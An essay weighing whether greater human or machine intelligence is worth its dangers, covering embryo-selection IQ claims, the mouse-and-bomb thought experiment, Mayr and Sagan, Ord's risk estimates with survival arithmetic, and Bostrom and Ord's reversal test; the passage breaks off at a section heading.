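# Is greater intelligence worth its dangers? The atomic bomb and the case for and against becoming more intelligent

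## What is being asked, and what it would mean to raise intelligence

The question is whether people should want more intelligence, in themselves or in machines, given what humans have already done with the intelligence they have. Useful and dangerous discoveries come from the same ability. In 1928 Alexander Fleming noticed that a mould was killing the bacteria in one of his dishes, and scientists at Oxford later turned it into a medicine, penicillin. In 1938 Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann unexpectedly found barium in uranium they had bombarded with neutrons. Within weeks Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch worked out that the nuclei had split, a reaction called fission, which powers the atomic bomb. In both cases, someone saw an odd result and refused to explain it away. Nobody knows how to cultivate the talent for discoveries like penicillin without also cultivating it for discoveries like fission.

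People who argue about this are often answering different questions: whether it was good that humans became intelligent, whether they should keep the intelligence they have, and whether they should add to it. An answer to one does not settle the others. Someone may be glad of vaccines and calculus and still expect the next discoveries to be worse than the last. Someone else may think the planet would have been better off if humans had remained unremarkable apes, yet want more intelligence now because the bombs exist and a less intelligent humanity would still have them. The first question is now about history and is useful mostly as evidence, while parents, governments and companies are already deciding whether to add more intelligence.

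Greater intelligence affects the person who has it and everyone else differently. People with higher IQs tend to have higher incomes and better health, and to understand more of the world, which many people value for its own sake. Some of this benefit comes at others' expense, because a better job that goes to one applicant does not go to another. Other people are also affected by what intelligent people produce, whether that is a vaccine that protects them or an engineered pathogen that could kill them. A trait can therefore benefit each person who has it and still make the world more dangerous when many people have it. Evidence that intelligent people live longer is good evidence about what parents should want for a child, but rather weak evidence about whether humanity should want to become more intelligent.

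### What the words mean

Intelligence here means the ability to solve problems where the bottleneck is thinking rather than strength, money or time. This is nearly the same definition as in *HIA and X-risk part 2*, an essay that collects reasons why human intelligence amplification (HIA) might make a catastrophe from AI more likely. Besides mathematics and engineering, the essay counts judgement, wisdom, creativity, memory, political charisma, steadiness under stress and empathy as intelligence, but not kindness, determination or conscientiousness. On this definition, a person can get much better at solving problems without getting any better at choosing which ones to solve.

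An IQ test consists of puzzles in reasoning, vocabulary, memory and similar skills, and the score ranks a person against others of the same age. Test makers set the average at 100 and the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, at 15, so about two thirds of people score between 85 and 115. The score misses much of the list above. No one has a good one-hour test of wisdom, or of whether a person's presence makes a team work better. *HIA and X-risk part 2* still uses IQ as its working measure, arguing that a trait that is hard to measure is hard to increase, but it admits that raising only the measurable part could distort things. This admission is important because, if wisdom is what keeps clever people from building the wrong thing, a method that raises IQ but not wisdom is the case that worries the critics.

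Cognitive enhancement is any means of raising intelligence above what it would otherwise be, including primary schooling. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. A war that killed a hundred million people would be horrific, but it would not be an existential catastrophe if the survivors could rebuild. Several later arguments depend on this distinction.

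### The methods, and how far along they are

Schooling and nutrition are the oldest methods and still reach the most people. An extra year of school raises measured IQ by a few points on average, and iodised salt prevents the mental impairment that iodine deficiency causes early in life. *Reproductive Tech That Promises Smart Babies Is Peddling Soft Eugenics*, a geneticist's opinion piece in Truthout, cites a recent study of identical twins raised apart, in which IQs could differ widely and schooling was the main explanation. The report is second-hand and such twins are rare, but the finding fits the rest of the evidence. In many countries, average scores rose by about three points a decade through much of the twentieth century. Psychologists still disagree over how much of the rise was intelligence and how much was practice at the kind of thinking that tests reward. Where nearly every child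 already eats enough and stays in school until eighteen, most of the easy gains have probably been made.

Drugs have had less effect. Caffeine, modafinil and methylphenidate help tired or distracted people stay awake and attentive, but their effects on the reasoning of healthy, rested people are small and uneven. None of them gives a healthy adult a lasting rise in IQ.

Embryo selection is the method that advanced most in 2025 and 2026. In vitro fertilisation (IVF) often produces several embryos, of which a clinic may transfer only one. A laboratory takes a few cells from each embryo and reads the DNA. A company then computes a polygenic score, which is a weighted sum over a very large number of genetic variants. Each variant's weight is tiny and comes from comparing the DNA and test results of hundreds of thousands of adults. The parents see the scores and choose an embryo, without any change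 to its DNA.

Several American companies sell embryo testing. Orchid Health calculates only health risks, according to Michigan Public (2026), while Herasight also predicts height, longevity and IQ, and Nucleus Genomics adds eye and hair colour. One Nucleus customer told CBS News she paid about $10,000 (*A fertility start-up offering embryo testing says it helps parents*). City News Service's *Super babies?* puts a full cycle of sequencing, scoring and selection at $50,000 to $200,000.

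Nucleus has made the boldest claim. In September 2026 it released a set of models called Vitruvian, and its founder, Kian Sadeghi, advertised 14 IQ points. But MeteoWeb's *Selezione genetica degli embrioni per quoziente intellettivo* (2026) points out that 14.3 points is the predicted gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring embryos in a hypothetical batch of ten. Since no couple would deliberately choose the lowest-scoring embryo, the fair comparison is with an average embryo from the same batch. According to Freedom Bunker's *AI Designer Babies?* (2026), the company's own whitepaper puts that difference at about 7 points with ten embryos and about 5 with five.

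Those smaller numbers follow from a short formula:

gain ≈ 15 × √(R²/2) × eₙ

R² is the share of the variation in intelligence that the score accounts for, which Nucleus puts at about 19 percent between siblings. It is divided by two because a polygenic score has only about half as much variance among one couple's embryos as in the population. The last term, eₙ, is how many standard deviations above average the best of n random draws is expected to be: 1.16 for five draws and 1.54 for ten. With these numbers, the formula gives 5.4 points for five embryos and 7.1 for ten, so the whitepaper's arithmetic is correct, assuming the 19 percent figure is accurate.

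The 19 percent figure is the most open to doubt. Nucleus tested the score on about 40,000 siblings of European ancestry, using a test of verbal and numerical reasoning, and then adjusted the result upward to account for the test's unreliability. Part of the predictive power of genetic scores for intelligence comes from differences between families, such as the parents' own education, which don't help tell one couple's embryos apart. *Polygenic Score Prediction Within and Between Sibling Pairs for Intelligence* found that about half of the predictive power came from such differences. Testing on siblings, as Nucleus did, is the right way to deal with this problem. But nobody has checked the forecasts against adults who were selected as embryos, because the oldest known children of such screening are only a little over five.

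Other estimates are mostly lower. *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (*Cell*, 2019) estimated an average gain of about 2.5 IQ points with the polygenic scores available then. Herasight claimed 6 to 9 points in 2025, according to *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection*. A sceptical piece, *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, calculates a gain of 6 points from choosing among ten embryos and compares it with the 8 points by which one person's score typically shifts between two tests a month apart. That comparison is a little unfair, because a 6-point gain is real even if a single test cannot detect it, but it does show how small the effect would look to a parent.

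Individual results also vary widely around the average. By Nucleus's own figures, the child from the best of ten embryos would outscore a randomly chosen sibling about seven times in ten, compared with five in ten by chance. The 2019 researchers looked at height in 28 large families, and the child predicted to be tallest was the tallest in only seven of them, according to Science News' *Why screening DNA for ‘designer babies’ probably won’t work*.

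In September 2026 the American advertising industry's watchdog found that Nucleus had overstated its accuracy for IQ, height, eye colour and disease risk, and Nucleus said that it would appeal, according to The Biotech Times' *NAD recommends Nucleus Genomics modify embryo screening ad claims* (2026). The watchdog said the evidence did not show that the company could identify the highest-IQ embryo in a group, though a score can help on average and still often miss the best embryo. The American Society for Reproductive Medicine had already advised clinics in December 2025 not to use polygenic screening, calling it "nascent and unproven". *A context-specific evaluation of polygenic embryo screening*, a study of breast-cancer scores, also argues against using it in everyday care, partly because no one has fully tested the scores on embryos.

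Gene editing would change an embryo's DNA rather than select from variation that arises by chance. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV, and a court later sent him to prison. He targeted a single gene, but intelligence depends on thousands of variants with tiny effects. An editor would therefore have to make many accurate changes in one embryo, often without knowing which of several neighbouring variants affects intelligence. No one has shown how to do this safely.

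Brain implants are at an even earlier stage as a way to raise intelligence. Companies such as Neuralink are testing devices that let paralysed people move a cursor by intending to move it, which restores a lost ability. Using electrodes to make a healthy adult brain reason better is still an open research problem.

The remaining option is machines that think for us. With AI systems, humanity can solve more problems without becoming more intelligent. This distinction may not matter much for the danger, since a weapon design works the same whether a person or a machine thought of it. Machine abilities are also improving within years, whereas embryo selection takes a generation to show results.

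### A few points and fifty points

Screening reaches too few children to make humanity smarter, although Sadeghi wrote when he announced Vitruvian, "AI is rapidly getting smarter. Now, humanity can too." City News Service reports an estimate that there were hundreds of screened children worldwide in 2025, while more than a hundred million children are born each year. A gain of seven points each slightly changes the prospects of a few hundred children but has no effect on the world's prospects.

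The strategic debate over whether more intelligent humans would cause catastrophes or prevent them assumes a much larger increase. *HIA and X-risk part 2* defines "strong" amplification as 30 or 50 IQ points and assumes that anyone could have it. Thirty points would take an average person to roughly the top 2 percent, and fifty to about the top one in 2,300. The size matters because some research problems need money or legwork, and a slightly cleverer workforce would solve them only slightly sooner. Others need a very difficult idea, and a hundred competent people may be no substitute for one exceptional person in finding it. If so, a large gain would change which discoveries are made at all, including dangerous ones.

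Embryo selection as clinics now practise it cannot produce a gain of 30 points, even if the science improves. Nucleus says that its score already captures about 62 percent of the common genetic variation in cognitive ability. Selecting from ten embryos with a perfect score of that type would gain about 9 points. Gwern calculated the same ceiling in *Embryo selection*, using data from 2016 and 2017. Each additional embryo adds less, and selecting from a hundred with the present score would gain about 12 points. Even with the perfect score, a couple would need a few million embryos to gain 30 points in one round.

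The proposals that could reach 30 points therefore rely on either large-scale editing or repeated rounds of selection. In repeated selection, a laboratory grows eggs and sperm from the chosen embryo's cells, makes new embryos from them and selects again. Each round reshuffles the genes, so the gains add up. Repeated selection would require human eggs grown from ordinary cells. The startup Conception is trying to make such eggs from blood, but the research is still at an early stage.

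Small gains matter when everybody gets them. If the population's average IQ rose by 5 points, the share of people above 145 would nearly triple, because the far end of a bell curve is thin. Schools and iodised salt reach whole populations. Embryo selection may do so one day, if IVF becomes an ordinary way of having children.

There are four views on whether raising intelligence is desirable. The first is that humans would be safer if they were less intelligent, because they would be unable to build atomic bombs. The second is that intelligence is worth its dangers because it also produces cures and defences, including those against natural plagues and asteroids. The third is that moral enhancement, which means making people more altruistic or just, usually by biological means, should come before any large gain in intelligence. The fourth is that the answer depends on whether humans or machines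 become more intelligent first.

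## The view that less intelligence would be safer, and the example of the mouse

Humans and mice descend from the same small mammal, which lived about 80 or 90 million years ago. Would it have been better if the human branch had never become more intelligent than the mouse branch? There would be no atomic bombs, but there would also be no hospitals or bread, and nobody who could ask whether building bombs would be a mistake.

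People who think less intelligence would be better usually have safety in mind. As a species becomes more capable, its worst or unluckiest members can do more harm. Humans, unlike mice, may now be able to wipe themselves out. Male house mice often kill pups they did not father, but nothing a mouse does can endanger mice on another continent. *A better mousetrap?* (Krieger, 2017), an opinion piece in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, reports that humans had about 70,000 nuclear weapons by the mid-1980s. A few people in a few capitals could order their use.

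Krieger opens with a saying that sums up this view, "Mankind invented the atomic bomb, but no mouse would ever construct a mousetrap." Like many people, he credits it to Albert Einstein, but he gives no source. A reader's comment under the article credits it to Werner Mitsch, a German writer of aphorisms (1936–2009), quotes a German wording and links to a blog about false quotations. A comment is weak evidence, but this one offers a plausible author and an original wording. People also often credit Einstein with things he didn't say, and Reucher (2021), in *Famous quotes*, calls him "the face of fake quotes". The saying is probably Mitsch's, so it is not good evidence of what Einstein thought.

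The saying that no mouse would build a mousetrap gives the mouse too much credit, because a mouse couldn't build one. In *The Paradox of Human Intelligence*, the Consumers' Association of Penang takes the saying to mean that animals act to survive and do not destroy their own kind, but some mice kill pups, and chimpanzees raid their neighbours. Still, being unable to do harm is as safe as choosing not to, and perhaps safer, since it does not depend on anyone's mood.

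The thought experiment has to go down to mice, or at least far below humans, because slightly less intelligent humans would most likely still have built the bomb, only somewhat later. The physicists of 1945 had much the same brains as people 50,000 years earlier, who had no metal. In between, humans had accumulated knowledge, written it down and become numerous enough for some of them to specialise in physics. Test scores also rose during the twentieth century, so the population that built the bomb would score well below 100 on today's norms. Ruling out the bomb would require a species that cannot accumulate knowledge from one generation to the next.

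### The case against being clever

Justin Gregg (2022) makes the case from research on animal minds in *What's so great about human intelligence?* His main example is causal reasoning, the ability to work out why something happened and not just what usually follows what. Some animals have a little of it. In one experiment, a stick suddenly pokes out of a hole in a wall near some crows. The stick frightens them if nobody has gone behind the wall, but they stay calm if they have seen a person go there first, apparently because they infer that the person is moving the stick. But most animals manage without causal reasoning. A dog that hides under the bed when it sees lightning is equally safe whether it thinks lightning causes thunder or has merely noticed that thunder comes next.

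Humans took causal reasoning much further and developed science, which led to medicine, weapons of mass destruction and the industries that are heating the climate. Gregg suspects that crows would end up in the same trouble if they kept evolving in this direction. He finds a similar pattern in other abilities that people are proud of. Language lets people share any thought, but it also lets them lie easily. The ability to guess what others believe makes it possible to manipulate them, which is how cult leaders can talk groups into mass suicide. Moral reasoning has led societies to justify war and genocide. This last example is the most troubling, because people would hope to use moral reasoning to keep the other abilities in check.

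In his book *If Nietzsche Were a Narwhal*, Gregg also argues that humans have what he calls prognostic myopia, meaning that they can foresee and change the distant future but find it hard to care about it. Natural selection shaped their feelings around food, rivals and children, where the consequences of a choice arrive within hours or years. A mouse is at least as short-sighted, but its choices have only short-range effects. When a government burns coal or builds warheads, the effects outlast the people who made the decision. This seems a better argument than the one about crows because it gives a specific cause for the danger, which is that humans' power to affect the distant future has grown much faster than their concern for it.

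Gregg's case is weakest where he infers that intelligence is no great advantage because most animals do without it. Most animals also do without wings, which are still a great advantage to birds. For most of history roughly half of all children died before growing up, and today fewer than one in twenty die before the age of five. Much of that change came from people working out what causes disease. Germ theory is useful to the parents of a child with cholera even though dogs have no use for it.

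An older and more technical version of the view appears in *A Debate Between Ernst Mayr and Carl Sagan* (Mayr and Sagan, 1996), a written exchange about whether to listen for radio signals from other planets. The two disagreed about how often evolution produces minds capable of sending such signals. Carl Sagan, an astronomer, expected it to happen fairly often because, other things being equal, "it is better to be smart than to be stupid". Ernst Mayr, an evolutionary biologist, replied that life on Earth refutes this. Eyes have evolved independently scores of times because they are useful, but high intelligence has evolved only once, among what he guessed to be as many as 50 billion species. Bacteria, fungi and plants have survived without it.

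Mayr suggested two explanations for why high intelligence is rare. Natural selection might not favour it at all, since millions of species "get along fine" without it. Or it may be extraordinarily difficult to acquire, because brains use a great deal of energy and high intelligence requires a long chain of unusual circumstances, such as mothers leaving the trees and having their arms free to carry helpless babies. He also argued that civilisations are always short-lived, and that of at least twenty in the past 10,000 years, only one learned to send and receive radio signals.

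Sagan had two good replies. The first was that bacteria did become intelligent, in that some of their descendants are humans. The second was that Mayr generalised selectively from a sample of one, Earth. If one planet is enough to generalise from, then planets with life produce a technological species well before their stars burn out, because Earth did so with another 5 billion years to go. Otherwise, the figure of one in 50 billion proves nothing either.

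Intelligence can be rare without being dangerous. A trait may be rare because it is hard to evolve, and neither of Mayr's explanations is that intelligence kills the species that have it. The fossil record shows no earlier species that built a civilisation and then destroyed it. The Neanderthals died out despite having brains as large as those of modern humans, but possibly because another intelligent species moved into their territory. Fallen civilisations are also weak evidence of the danger, because people usually survive them. People went on living in Iraq, for example, after the cities of Sumer fell into ruin.

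Mayr's reputation for predicting self-destruction comes mostly from others. Heinberg (2025) begins *Are We Too Smart for Our Own Good?* by reporting that Mayr decided late in life that high intelligence may be a "lethal mutation". That phrase does not appear in Mayr's debate with Sagan, which Heinberg goes on to quote. The claim is better treated as Heinberg's own, and he argues for it.

Heinberg, who writes about energy and the environment, accepts that intelligence helped humans to survive but thinks that the advantage "appears to be temporary". He says that nuclear weapons, toxic chemicals, fossil fuels and the loss of other species are converging and could bring down industrial civilisation within decades. He argues that clever people work on the problems that cleverness can solve and put off the rest, which then get worse. The problems they put off are mostly about limits. In 1865 the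 economist William Stanley Jevons noticed that more efficient use of coal had led Britain to mine more of it, because efficiency made coal worth using for more things. Heinberg expects most technical fixes for climate change to have the same effect. He thinks the real solution is to extract less fossil fuel, which takes self-restraint.

Heinberg underrates how much cleverness helps people show restraint. Governments agreed to stop making the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer after chemists had discovered the damage and industry had found substitutes. Giving something up is much easier with an alternative. But he is right that the substitutes alone would not have been enough, because governments also had to agree to stop.

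Heinberg suspects that intelligence is fatal, but he shows little wish to reduce it. He concedes that humans cannot quickly un-evolve their brains, and that encouraging ignorance would have terrible results in the short term. He asks instead for "ecological wisdom", by which he means good judgement about limits and about how each action affects everything else. Wisdom and judgement count as intelligence on the broad definition in *HIA and X-risk part 2*, so he is asking for more of one kind of intelligence, together with the will to use it.

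### The silent sky

The lack of any sign of other civilisations might be evidence that technological species usually destroy themselves. The Milky Way has some 400 billion stars, many of them much older than the Sun, so any civilisations out there have had a long head start on ours. In 1950 the physicist Enrico Fermi remarked that it was odd that nobody had seen any. Heinberg gives the two usual explanations, which are that high intelligence rarely evolves or that it tends to extinguish itself before it can make contact.

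An equation that the astronomer Frank Drake wrote in the early 1960s shows how the two compete. It estimates N, the number of detectable civilisations in the galaxy at one time:

N = N* × f_p × n_e × f_l × f_i × f_c × f_L

N* is the number of stars, f_p the fraction that have planets, and n_e the number of suitable planets per system. The next three terms are the fraction of those planets on which life begins, the fraction of planets with life that produce intelligence, and the fraction of intelligent species that build radios or similar technology. The last, f_L, is the fraction of a planet's lifetime during which such a civilisation exists. The absence of detected signals suggests that the product is small, but we can't tell from it which term is responsible.

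Suppose that technological civilisations last 550 years on average and planets last 10 billion. Then f_L is about 0.00000006. With 400 billion stars and every other fraction set to one, the galaxy would still contain about 22,000 civilisations at any moment, so short lives alone would not leave it empty. But if intelligence arises on only one living planet in a trillion, the galaxy would be silent however long civilisations lasted.

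The two arguments that Heinberg takes from the debate are hard to use together, because the stronger Mayr's case that intelligence almost never evolves, the less self-destruction is needed to explain the silence. The economist Robin Hanson calls whatever stops dead matter from becoming a visible civilisation the Great Filter, and nobody knows whether humans have already passed it. Sagan, writing in the magazine *Cosmic Search*, called estimates of the number of civilisations "little better than guesses", and thought the lifetime of a civilisation was among the least known terms in them. The silence should make people somewhat more worried about self-destruction, but it is weak evidence. The estimates for humans are better, though they are also partly guesses.

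### How long each would last

Anyone who prefers the mouse for its safety is predicting that the less intelligent species would last longer. The prediction can be put in figures using a hazard rate, the probability that a catastrophe happens in a given year if it has not happened before. When the rate is constant, the expected time until the catastrophe is one divided by the rate:

expected survival = 1 / h years

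It works like waiting to roll a six with a fair die. The chance on each throw is 1 in 6, so it takes six throws on average.

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at about 1 in 6, which is his considered judgement and not a measurement. If the risk is the same every year, the yearly chance h satisfies (1 − h)^100 = 5/6, so h is about 0.0018. At that rate, the average time to a catastrophe would be about 550 years, and half of all species facing that risk would meet one within about 380 years.

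Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Michael Bonsall estimated in 2019 how often natural causes such as asteroids, volcanoes and disease would wipe out humans. *Homo sapiens* has already lasted at least 200,000 years. If the natural risk of extinction were 1 in 87,000 a year, the species would have had only about a 10 percent chance of surviving that long, and a higher risk would make the chance even smaller. So the true risk is probably lower than 1 in 87,000. From the longer history of the genus *Homo*, they got a limit ten times lower. On the more cautious figure, a less intelligent species that faced only natural dangers could expect to last at least 87,000 years.

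That is nearly 160 times as long as 550 years, so if the danger that humans have created never falls, a creature with the mind of a mouse would be expected to last far longer than humans. Natural risks to humans are an imperfect guide to the risks such a creature would face, since early humans had fire, clothing and several continents to spread over, but the gap is far too wide for this difference to close it.

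Now suppose that the danger lasts for one century and then passes, because people have learned to control what they have invented. Humans get through with a probability of 5 in 6, and those who get through can expect to last L more years. Intelligence wins on duration if

(5/6) × L > 87,000

which means that L has to be more than about 104,000 years. This is a modest demand compared with the age of the species, and a trivial one compared with the hundreds of millions of years for which the Earth should remain habitable.

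But it is stricter than it looks. For survivors to expect 104,000 years, their total risk from every cause has to fall below 1 in 104,000 a year, or roughly 1 in 1,000 a century. That is well over a hundred times lower than Ord's figure for this century. Eliminating every human-made danger would not be enough. If natural risk stayed at 1 in 87,000 a year, the survivors would last 87,000 years on average, and the 1 in 6 chance of no survivors would lower the overall average to 72,500. To make up for that chance, intelligence would also have to remove more than a sixth of the natural risk.

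The length of the dangerous period makes a large difference. If the risk stays at 1 in 6 for each century of danger, the survivors have to last this long for intelligence to come out ahead:

| Length of the dangerous period | Chance of getting through it | Years survivors must expect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 century | 83% | 104,000 |
| 5 centuries | 40% | 216,000 |
| 10 centuries | 16% | 539,000 |
| 20 centuries | 2.6% | 3.3 million |

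A typical mammal species lasts roughly a million years, so the survivors of twenty dangerous centuries would need to last longer than most mammal species. Ord himself thinks the danger is temporary, and gives humanity about an even chance of avoiding every existential catastrophe. With those odds, survivors would need to expect to last about 174,000 years.

An average like this can depend mostly on an unlikely outcome. If survivors have even a 1 percent chance of lasting 100 million years, that chance adds a million years to their expected survival and outweighs everything else in the calculation. Some people find this a compelling reason to value a technological future. But it is also reasonable to be suspicious when something that is 99 percent likely not to happen outweighs the mouse's 87,000 years.

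The atomic bomb accounts for only a small part of the risk behind the 550-year figure. Ord put the existential risk from nuclear war at about 1 in 1,000 over the century, compared with 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics and 1 in 10 for AI. His estimate for nuclear war does not count a war whose survivors rebuilt. A constant risk of 1 in 1,000 a century, added to the natural risk, would give an expected survival of about 46,500 years. By Ord's estimates, the bomb roughly halves how long humans can expect to last, but newer technologies account for most of the fall to 550 years and are therefore stronger examples for people who think less intelligence would be safer.

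The danger might be temporary if defences catch up with weapons, or if people settle in enough places that no single disaster can reach all of them. It might also be permanent, since nobody can unlearn how to build a bomb and people keep inventing things. The arithmetic doesn't settle which, but it shows that the comparison depends almost entirely on the answer. If the danger is permanent, no plausible improvement in asteroid defence will make intelligent life likely to outlast the mouse. If it passes quickly, the mouse is likely to last longer only if its natural risk of extinction is well below the cautious figure.

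### What a mouse cannot do

Sagan thought natural dangers were serious enough to refute the view that less intelligence would be safer. He wrote that a civilisation of poets or Bronze Age warriors might never discover radio, but that sooner or later an asteroid would destroy it. He put the chance of an impact large enough to end civilisation at about 1 in 2,000 a century. Only a species with telescopes, radar and rockets could prevent one, so any civilisation that lasts must have them.

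Mayr called this totally unrealistic and asked how the survivors of earlier impacts could have been selected for skill in electronics. His point about evolution is fair, because asteroids strike too rarely to select for that skill. But Sagan's argument depends only on impacts removing the species that cannot stop them, however the others gained that ability.

Most impacts of the kind Sagan described would leave people alive somewhere. If they all killed everyone, asteroids would account for more than two fifths of a natural extinction risk of 1 in 87,000 a year, and a perfect defence would more than cover the sixth that intelligence has to save. Their actual share is much smaller. Animals can also partly do without such a defence. Some small mammals, including ancestors of mice and humans, survived the impact that killed off the dinosaurs. They could not detect or deflect an asteroid, but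 they were small, bred fast and needed little food. Most mammal species of the time probably did die out, so the survival of mammals as a group does not show that any one species was likely to survive.

Humans have begun to do what Sagan described. Astronomers have found the great majority of near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre wide, and in 2022 NASA crashed a spacecraft into the small asteroid Dimorphos and measurably changed its orbit. No one has yet had to deflect a dangerous asteroid.

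Intelligence also protects against disease. Vaccination ended smallpox, which killed around 300 million people in the twentieth century. Rodents cannot make vaccines. On Christmas Island, in the Indian Ocean, two native species of rat died out within a few years of 1899, probably from a parasite carried by black rats that had arrived on a ship. Human ingenuity therefore caused this outbreak, but diseases also spread without ships, and a species that cannot work out what is killing it depends on some of its members being resistant.

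### What a long survival is worth

A species could last a very long time without its members having lives that anyone would choose. In *Utilitarianism*, the philosopher John Stuart Mill wrote that it is "better to be Socrates dissatisfied than a fool satisfied", and better to be a dissatisfied human than a satisfied pig. He held that one pleasure is of higher quality than another if nearly everyone who knows both prefers it and would not give it up for any amount of the other. Socrates can compare the pleasures of eating and sleeping with those of philosophy because he knows both, which the pig does not. By Mill's test, a few centuries of human life could be worth more than many centuries of mouse life.

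But all of Mill's judges are human. Socrates has eaten dinner, but never as a pig does, with a pig's nose and no thought of tomorrow, so his verdict compares two kinds of human experience. The judges may also prefer their life because they already have it, a bias that the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord designed their reversal test to detect. Mill explains well why humans would refuse to become mice, but he gives no reason to think that a mouse is missing anything it could want.

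Still, the satisfied pig may be a poor guide to the life of a wild mouse. A female house mouse can have five or more litters a year, with about six pups in each. If the number of mice stays roughly level, on average only two of her young live to replace her and her mate. The rest starve, freeze, fall ill or get eaten, usually while very young. Mice almost certainly feel some of this, so there would have been agony even in a world without atomic bombs. In 2010 Jeffrey Mogil's laboratory at McGill University published the Mouse Grimace Scale, which observers can use to score a mouse's pain from its eyes, nose, cheeks, ears and whiskers.

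Humans have added a great deal of suffering, much of it to the lives of other animals. Slaughterhouses kill more than 80 billion land animals a year, many of which have spent their lives in crowded sheds. If the question is whether the planet as a whole would have been better off, this suffering may be a stronger argument for the mouse than the bomb is, because it has already happened on an enormous scale.

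Some people care about the total amount of life as well as how long a species lasts. Eight billion humans living for 550 years would have about 4.4 trillion years of life. Five million, a plausible number for humans before farming, would have about a tenth as much in 87,000 years. So intelligence could increase the total amount of human life even if it greatly shortened the species' survival. But creatures as small as mice could be at least as numerous as modern humans, and if they also lasted longer, they would have more total life. That would favor less intelligence unless a year of human life counts for more than a year of a mouse's, which is the question Mill's judges were meant to settle.

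### From having intelligence to adding more

The example of the mouse shows that intelligence is not automatically good for the species that has it. Humans could acquire an ability that made their lives richer and their extinction more likely. Someone who thinks becoming intelligent was worth it has to point to what humans got in return, or to a safer future that has not arrived yet. It is not yet known whether intelligence will help humans survive longer as a species.

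Even if mice are safe and humans are in danger, it does not follow that more intelligent humans would be in more danger. The danger might keep rising with intelligence, or it might peak where a species is clever enough to build a bomb but not wise enough to live with one, and then fall. Mice are below any such peak, so their safety is not evidence of what happens beyond it.

Humans also could not regain the mouse's kind of safety just by becoming less intelligent. They would still have warheads, reactors and laboratories full of dangerous viruses, and less intelligent people would be looking after them. To be as safe as the mouse is from such dangers, humanity would have to lose its knowledge and machines as well, and most of the 8 billion people who depend on them for food would die.

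Someone deciding now needs to know how more intelligence would change both the danger per century and the number of dangerous centuries, and it could easily raise one while lowering the other. With a risk of 1 in 6 a century for five centuries, humanity has a 40 percent chance of getting through. If more intelligence doubled the risk to 1 in 3 but cut the dangerous period to two centuries, the chance would rise to 44 percent. If the period lasted three centuries instead, the chance would be 30 percent, lower than without the added intelligence.

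## The view that more intelligence is worth its dangers

Andrew Ng, a computer scientist and well-known teacher of machine learning, likes to ask people who tell him they are afraid of AI whether the world is better off with more intelligence or less. He gives his own answer in a letter to his readers, *The World Needs More Intelligence*. He thinks that people getting smarter and better educated has driven much of civilisation's progress, and that more intelligence, human or artificial, would help with large problems such as climate change. Skilled doctors and patient tutors are expensive now because it costs a lot to feed, raise and train a person. Ng expects machines to make the same help cheap for everyone.

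Ng admits that people can use intelligence for evil purposes, but he makes the question too easy by defining intelligence as the ability to apply skills and knowledge "to make good decisions". If the decisions have to be good, hardly anyone could want less intelligence. The physicists who built the atomic bomb were extremely good at solving problems, but whether they should have solved that one is a separate question. If intelligence is only the ability to solve problems that are limited by thinking, whether more of it is worth the dangers is an open question.

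His evidence is also about the past, and someone can be glad of that progress without expecting the next increase in intelligence to be worth it too. Still, many people who would hate to lose any of their intelligence are uneasy about gaining more, and it is fair to ask them why.

### A preference for things as they are

Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, suspect that much of this unease is a mistake. They imagine a safe and affordable way to raise intelligence, such as genetic engineering, and ask whether its long-term consequences would be good on balance. They set aside moral rules that might forbid it whatever the consequences. Nobody can calculate these consequences, so people have to judge them partly by intuition, as they do when deciding whether to marry. If a bias distorts that intuition, removing the bias may help more than collecting more facts.

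The bias Bostrom and Ord have in mind is status quo bias, an irrational preference for an option because it keeps things as they are. In one experiment, researchers randomly gave students either a decorated mug or a large chocolate bar, then let them swap. About half of the students should have received the gift they liked less, but about 90 percent kept what they had. Bostrom and Ord do not rely much on this result, because people may grow fond of a mug once they own it, which would not be an error.

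Fondness is a weaker explanation for the results of a survey of two groups of electricity customers in California, one of which had a much more reliable supply than the other. Researchers asked both groups to choose among six combinations of reliability and price, one of them labelled the status quo. About 60 percent of the customers with the reliable supply chose to keep it, and fewer than 6 percent wanted the cheaper, less reliable service that the other group had. Among the customers with the unreliable supply, 58 percent chose to keep it, and fewer than 6 percent wanted the reliable one. Perhaps the second group had bought candles and learned to cope, but it would be odd if both groups already had the service that suited them.

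Part of the cause seems to be that losses feel larger than gains of the same size. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. One programme would save 200 people for certain, and the other had a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Given this description, 72 percent preferred the certain option. Another group read about the same programmes in terms of deaths, and only 22 percent chose the certain option, in which 400 people would die. Most changes bring both gains and losses, so people who give losses extra weight will tend to keep things as they are.

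These experiments show that the bias is common, which is a reason to look for it in the debate over enhancement. But none of them is about intelligence, so they do not prove that the bias is present in that debate.

### The reversal test

To test for status quo bias, Bostrom and Ord ask people who oppose raising intelligence whether it would be good to lower it. Most say no, which commits them to thinking that the present level is a local optimum, meaning that a small change in either direction would make things worse. Intelligence could take a wide range of values, and only a few of them can be local optima, so it would be quite a coincidence if humans happened to be at one. Opponents therefore need to explain why we would be. If they can't, Bostrom and Ord think there is reason to suspect status quo bias.

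If someone claims that either raising or lowering human intelligence would make things worse, they might be right, but we would want to know how it came to be at the best level.

Sometimes there is a good reason to keep a trait as it is. Bostrom and Ord imagine a procedure that would make everyone four inches taller. People have designed clothes, buildings and vehicles for the present range of heights, and there is no obvious benefit from everyone being taller. Someone can also pass the test by wanting a change in the opposite direction. The philosopher Michael Sandel opposes genetic enhancement because he thinks parents should be open to whatever child they happen to get. He seems to believe that parents already have too much influence over their children. Someone with that view is not defending the status quo, so Bostrom and Ord accept that he may pass.

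### Four defences of the present level

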